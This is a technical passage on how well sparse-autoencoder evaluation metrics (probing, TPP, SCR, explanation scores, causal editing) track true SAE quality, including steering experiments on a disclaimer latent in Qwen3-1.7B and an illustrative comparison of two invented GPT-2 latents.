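When two scores conflict on a language model, nobody can look up which SAE is really better. Chanin therefore tested the scores in SAEBench, the benchmark collection by Karvonen and colleagues, on SAEs for the synthetic data of SynthSAEBench. The test used 35 SAEs, covering the same five architectures as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's runs (so not plain TopK) at seven $L_0$ values each. For every SAE, Chanin computed the MCC (which scores the directions) and the mean $F_1$ (which scores when the latents fire), and then ran synthetic versions of three benchmarks:

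- **Sparse probing.** A classifier that may use only a few latents has to detect a planted feature, or a combination such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098". There were 92 such tasks.
- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP).** Four features exclude one another, and each has its own classifier. The experimenter removes the $N$ latents that matter most to one classifier. The score is that classifier's loss of accuracy minus the average loss of the other three.
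- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR).** A classifier learns from examples in which two features always occur together, so it may rely on the wrong one. The experimenter removes the $N$ latents most associated with the wrong feature and measures how much of the bias disappears.

The table gives the rank correlation between each benchmark and the true quality of the SAEs. The correlation is 1 if the benchmark orders them correctly and −1 if it reverses the order.

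| Benchmark | Latents used or removed | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, single features | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Probing, single features | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Probing, combinations | 16 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Chanin counts a benchmark as successful if it tracks either the MCC or $F_1$, which is generous. Since a higher $L_0$ tends to lower $F_1$ but not the MCC in these SAEs, a score that simply increased with $L_0$ could correlate positively with the MCC and negatively with $F_1$. TPP with 500 latents and probing for single features with 16 latents both show this pattern. Probing for combinations is more convincing because it correlates positively with both measures.

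SCR with ten latents also has two positive correlations, but the perfect hand-built SAE scored lower on it than 11 of the 35 trained ones. When 50 or more latents are removed, better SAEs tend to score worse. Oddly, TPP tracked the MCC better for rare features, which were not expected to have their own latents, than for the features the SAEs should have learned.

Probing's weakness is that it saturates. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE detected single features with accuracy above 0.99, although the SAEs' MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The benchmark can identify a poor SAE but cannot distinguish a mediocre one from a good one.

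Probing with one latent is the closest of these benchmarks to Gao and colleagues' probe loss. The 0.70 correlation between this benchmark and the MCC gives probe loss some indirect support, although probe loss uses pre-activations and measures cross-entropy instead of accuracy. The benchmark's lower correlation with $F_1$ is consistent with the choice of threshold, since a classifier can ignore faint firings that would lower a latent's precision.

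### What a shuffled decoder does to the scores

Judged explanations need real text, and causal editing needs a real language model, so neither can run on SynthSAEBench. Chanin instead damaged a public Gemma Scope SAE in two ways. One version had the shuffled decoder described earlier, in which each latent adds another latent's direction. The other had random weights and a threshold that gave it the same $L_0$.

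| SAE | Probing, five latents | Explanation score | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

Probing and explanation scores depend only on when latents fire, so shuffling the decoder did not change them. The causal editing score fell to 0.29, well below the roughly 0.5 that an edit with no effect would score. The random SAE's explanation score of 0.694 is slightly below the score of about 0.71 that a judge who always answered "no" would get on the standard version of this test.

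Gao and colleagues' ablation score would in principle detect the shuffling, because it is computed by removing decoder directions from a running model. But SynthSAEBench has no later layers or logits, so its planted features can't be used to test whether a lower ablation score means a better latent.

### Agreement on language-model SAEs

Chanin also trained two sets of SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and ran the benchmarks at many points during training. The first set contained four very different SAEs, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, with $k$ = 50 or 100. The average rank correlation between two metrics was 0.44 across 30 metrics. The second set contained four variants of the Matryoshka design that differed in one setting, and the average correlation was only 0.08 across 17 metrics.

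Each set has only four SAEs to rank, so a correlation between any single pair of metrics is weak evidence. Across four SAEs, the correlation between two unrelated metrics would have a standard deviation of 0.58. Chanin mentions a correlation of −0.4 between probing with one latent and probing with ten among the similar SAEs, but chance could easily produce that. The averages are more informative, and they suggest that the metrics can detect large differences between SAEs but not the small ones that researchers usually want to measure.

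Part of the trouble is noise, since scores varied when Chanin repeated each benchmark on the same SAE with different random seeds. If two SAEs are evaluated once each, a difference in accuracy of less than 0.035 is unreliable for probing with one latent, as is a difference of less than 0.016 in the explanation score. A newer version of probing, which uses 113 datasets instead of five, reduces the limit for one latent to 0.004. With 500 latents removed, the TPP and SCR scores got worse as the SAEs trained, which is a more basic failure than noise.

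Chanin recommends reporting reconstruction measures, both versions of probing, the explanation score and the combined causal-editing score, and advises against TPP and SCR. He recommends the explanation score and causal editing because they have low noise and improve during training, but neither has passed a test against planted features.

### Matching directions without matching effects

The MCC and $F_1$ cover directions and firing, but not the effects of changing a latent. To compare directions with effects in toy models, Bal trained SAEs with an L1 penalty and TopK SAEs from three random starts per setting, then ablated and steered the latent most similar to each planted feature. Across features, cosine similarity had a correlation of 0.657 with how specifically the intervention changed the right feature, so it accounts for about 43% of the variance in specificity.

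In the SAE that Bal deliberately trained poorly, the matched latents of 17 of the 22 features never fired when the feature was present on its own, so interference from other features cannot explain the failure. One of these latents had a cosine of 0.92 with its feature, so a threshold of 0.9 would have counted that feature as recovered.

This is an informal result from one small toy model, and the figure of 17 out of 22 exaggerates the problem. In 8 dimensions, even random directions often come close to a feature, so some of the 17 matches may never have been good. A silent latent also has no ablation effect by definition, so the experiment partly tests the encoder again.

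### Predicting an intervention from activations

On a real model, researchers often select latents whose activations vary with some behaviour, then ablate or steer them to change that behaviour. Guo and colleagues tested how well this variation in activations predicts the effect of the intervention. They used GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B on eleven tasks, such as naming a country's language, and defined the outcome $F$ as the log probability of the correct answer.

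For each selected latent $j$, they fitted a line that predicts $F$ from how far the activation vector at the prompt's last token points along the decoder direction $d_j$. If the line has slope $\beta$, it implies that ablating the latent changes $F$ by $-\beta$ times the latent's mean activation at that token. They compared this with an estimate from the model's gradients:

$$\alpha_j = -E\left[\sum_t z_j(t)\; d_j \cdot \nabla_t F\right]$$

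Here $z_j(t)$ is the latent's activation at token $t$, and $\nabla_t F$ describes how $F$ changes when the activation vector at that token changes slightly. The sum covers every token after the first.

Suppose a latent fires only on "Turkey" in the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", with an activation of 4. If a step of length one along its direction at that token raises $F$ by 0.2, the gradient estimate for ablation is −0.8. The fitted line implies a change of zero, because the latent is inactive at the last token.

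Such cases were common in GPT-2 and the Gemma models, where 29–37% of the selected pairs of latent and task had an estimated effect above 0.001 while the line implied a smaller change or none. Nearly all the latents in these pairs never fired at the last token. In Llama the share was only 4%, but there were just 23 pairs. Guo and colleagues measure $F$ in standard deviations, so the cutoff of 0.001 is very low and many of these effects may be too small to matter. The effects are also estimated from gradients, not measured by ablation.

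When Guo and colleagues averaged over all positions, the fitted lines reflected most of the previously missed effects but still overestimated their size. Even for steering at the last token, the slope $\beta$ was typically 20 to 35 times as large as the gradient estimate.

One reason is that latents vary together. Suppose that two latents always fire with the same strength, but only the second affects the answer. A line fitted to the first has a slope of 1, although steering the first does nothing. More data of the same kind would not help, because the two latents would still fire with the same strength. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that two models can give the same output for every activation in the data and still respond differently to an edit that moves outside the range of variation in those data. Their own evaluation compared at most eleven prompts with the same answer and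 length at a time. The differences between eleven activations span at most ten dimensions, and almost all of a typical steering edit lay outside them.

In the single-latent ablations described earlier, the fitted lines correctly predicted the direction of the change in only 17–35% of cases where the ablation had an effect, compared with 91–97% for gradients. The lines scored below 50% partly because a prediction of zero counted as wrong.

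Density, kurtosis and explanation scores also use only observed activations, so they have the same limit. Gradients can address it by estimating an edit's effect with only one backward pass per prompt, as long as the edit is not too strong. When Guo and colleagues steered with five times a latent's maximum activation, the gradient estimate was off by more than half for most pairs.

### A label that does not describe the effect of steering

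A label can also fit a latent's activations but fail to describe what the latent does. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, examined a latent in a TopK SAE for Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model. The latent fired most strongly on phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions", so they labelled it "AI self-disclaimer". They then added different multiples of its decoder direction while the model answered eight questions about itself, 12 times each.

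| Multiple added | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| −1,000 | 3.1% |
| −500 | 72.9% |
| 0 | 87.5% |
| +500 | 34.4% |
| +1,000 | 0% |

Adding the direction removed disclaimers, which should not happen if the direction simply produced them. At +500 the model often wrote in a contemplative voice instead, about pondering "the nature of thought". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes when the latent normally fires, not the effect of its direction.

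However, the steering in the Qwen result also degraded the answers. It added 500, about a third of the average length of the activation vector. Only 12 of the 96 answers were free of repeated phrases and had a normal variety of words, compared with 89 without steering. The usual checks for broken text, which look for very short answers and repeated words, flagged none of the 96. The researchers screened all 50 of their top-ranked latents for similar switches and found no other coherent case.

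They consider a latent in Gemma 2 2B the better example. Its label was also about disclaimers, and with −200 added, the text stayed almost as varied as normal. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 97% to 61%, while the share with a "we" voice, as in "We could say we'd go with", rose from 6% to 100%. The fall is consistent with the label, since subtracting a disclaimer direction should reduce disclaimers. Every answer used the "we" voice, so the 61% with a disclaimer had both, and the change was less of a switch than the paper suggests. But the "we" voice couldn't be predicted from the label, which is reason enough to test a latent at several strengths, in both directions, before trusting its label.

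Another of their experiments examined latents that matter only in combination. Suppressing any one of three Qwen latents by 500 left answers to practical requests, such as a recipe for tomato soup, intact. When they suppressed all three together, 7 of 72 answers kept their outline but filled it with meaningless codes. None of 360 answers did so when they suppressed five other sets of three. The other sets did more damage of the ordinary kind, such as endless repetition, so the result concerns the type of failure and not its severity. Ablating latents one at a time can therefore miss what they do together.

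### Two latents with conflicting scores

Suppose a TopK SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small has the following two latents, both invented for this example.

| Measure | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| N2G precision | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| N2G recall | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Share of logits affected by ablation | 60% | 3% |
| Largest change in a logit | 0.02 | 1.5 |

Latent A fires on the word "Monday", so its activations are easy to explain, but its downstream effects are not sparse. Latent B has sparse effects, since ablating it mostly lowers the logit of the closing bracket, but its activations are hard to explain. Averaging explainability and sparsity of effects would give the two latents similar scores, although they have opposite problems.

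It is clear when latent A fires, but not what effect it has. Its share of 60% is close to the 64% for random changes, but the share is not very informative when the changes are this small. The experimenter should first compare ablating the latent with removing a random vector of the same length. If the ablation has no larger effect, latent A may still matter later in the text, since the ablation score covers only 16 positions. This is easy to check with passages that mention "Monday" again 40 tokens later. Another latent may also carry the same information. Suppose that ablating latent A lowers the logit of the second "Monday" by 0.02, ablating a latent for days of the week lowers it by 0.05, and ablating both lowers it by 1.2. The model then does use latent A's information, and the single ablations had little effect because either latent was enough.

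Latent B has a strong and narrow effect but no good explanation. Its current explanation has an $F_1$ of 0.13, which is poor but above the 0.05 of an explanation that predicts firing everywhere. The effect suggests a better explanation, "inside an open bracket". N2G could not have found this explanation, because the opening bracket may be any number of tokens back. To test it, the experimenter takes 200 passages with an open bracket and makes a copy of each without the bracket. Suppose latent B fires in 170 of the originals and in 2 of the copies.

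Because brackets are rare, latent B can score nearly perfectly and still have many of its firings outside them. If 2% of tokens in ordinary text are inside brackets, latent B fires correctly on 1.7% of all tokens. If it also fires on 1% of the remaining tokens, that adds almost 1 percentage point. The total matches the measured density of 2.7%, and about 37% of latent B's firings are then outside brackets. If these firings are weak, they barely change the logits, and the explanation covers nearly everything latent B does to the output. If they are as strong as the firings inside brackets, the explanation is too narrow, and the experimenter has to read the passages where latent B fires without a bracket.
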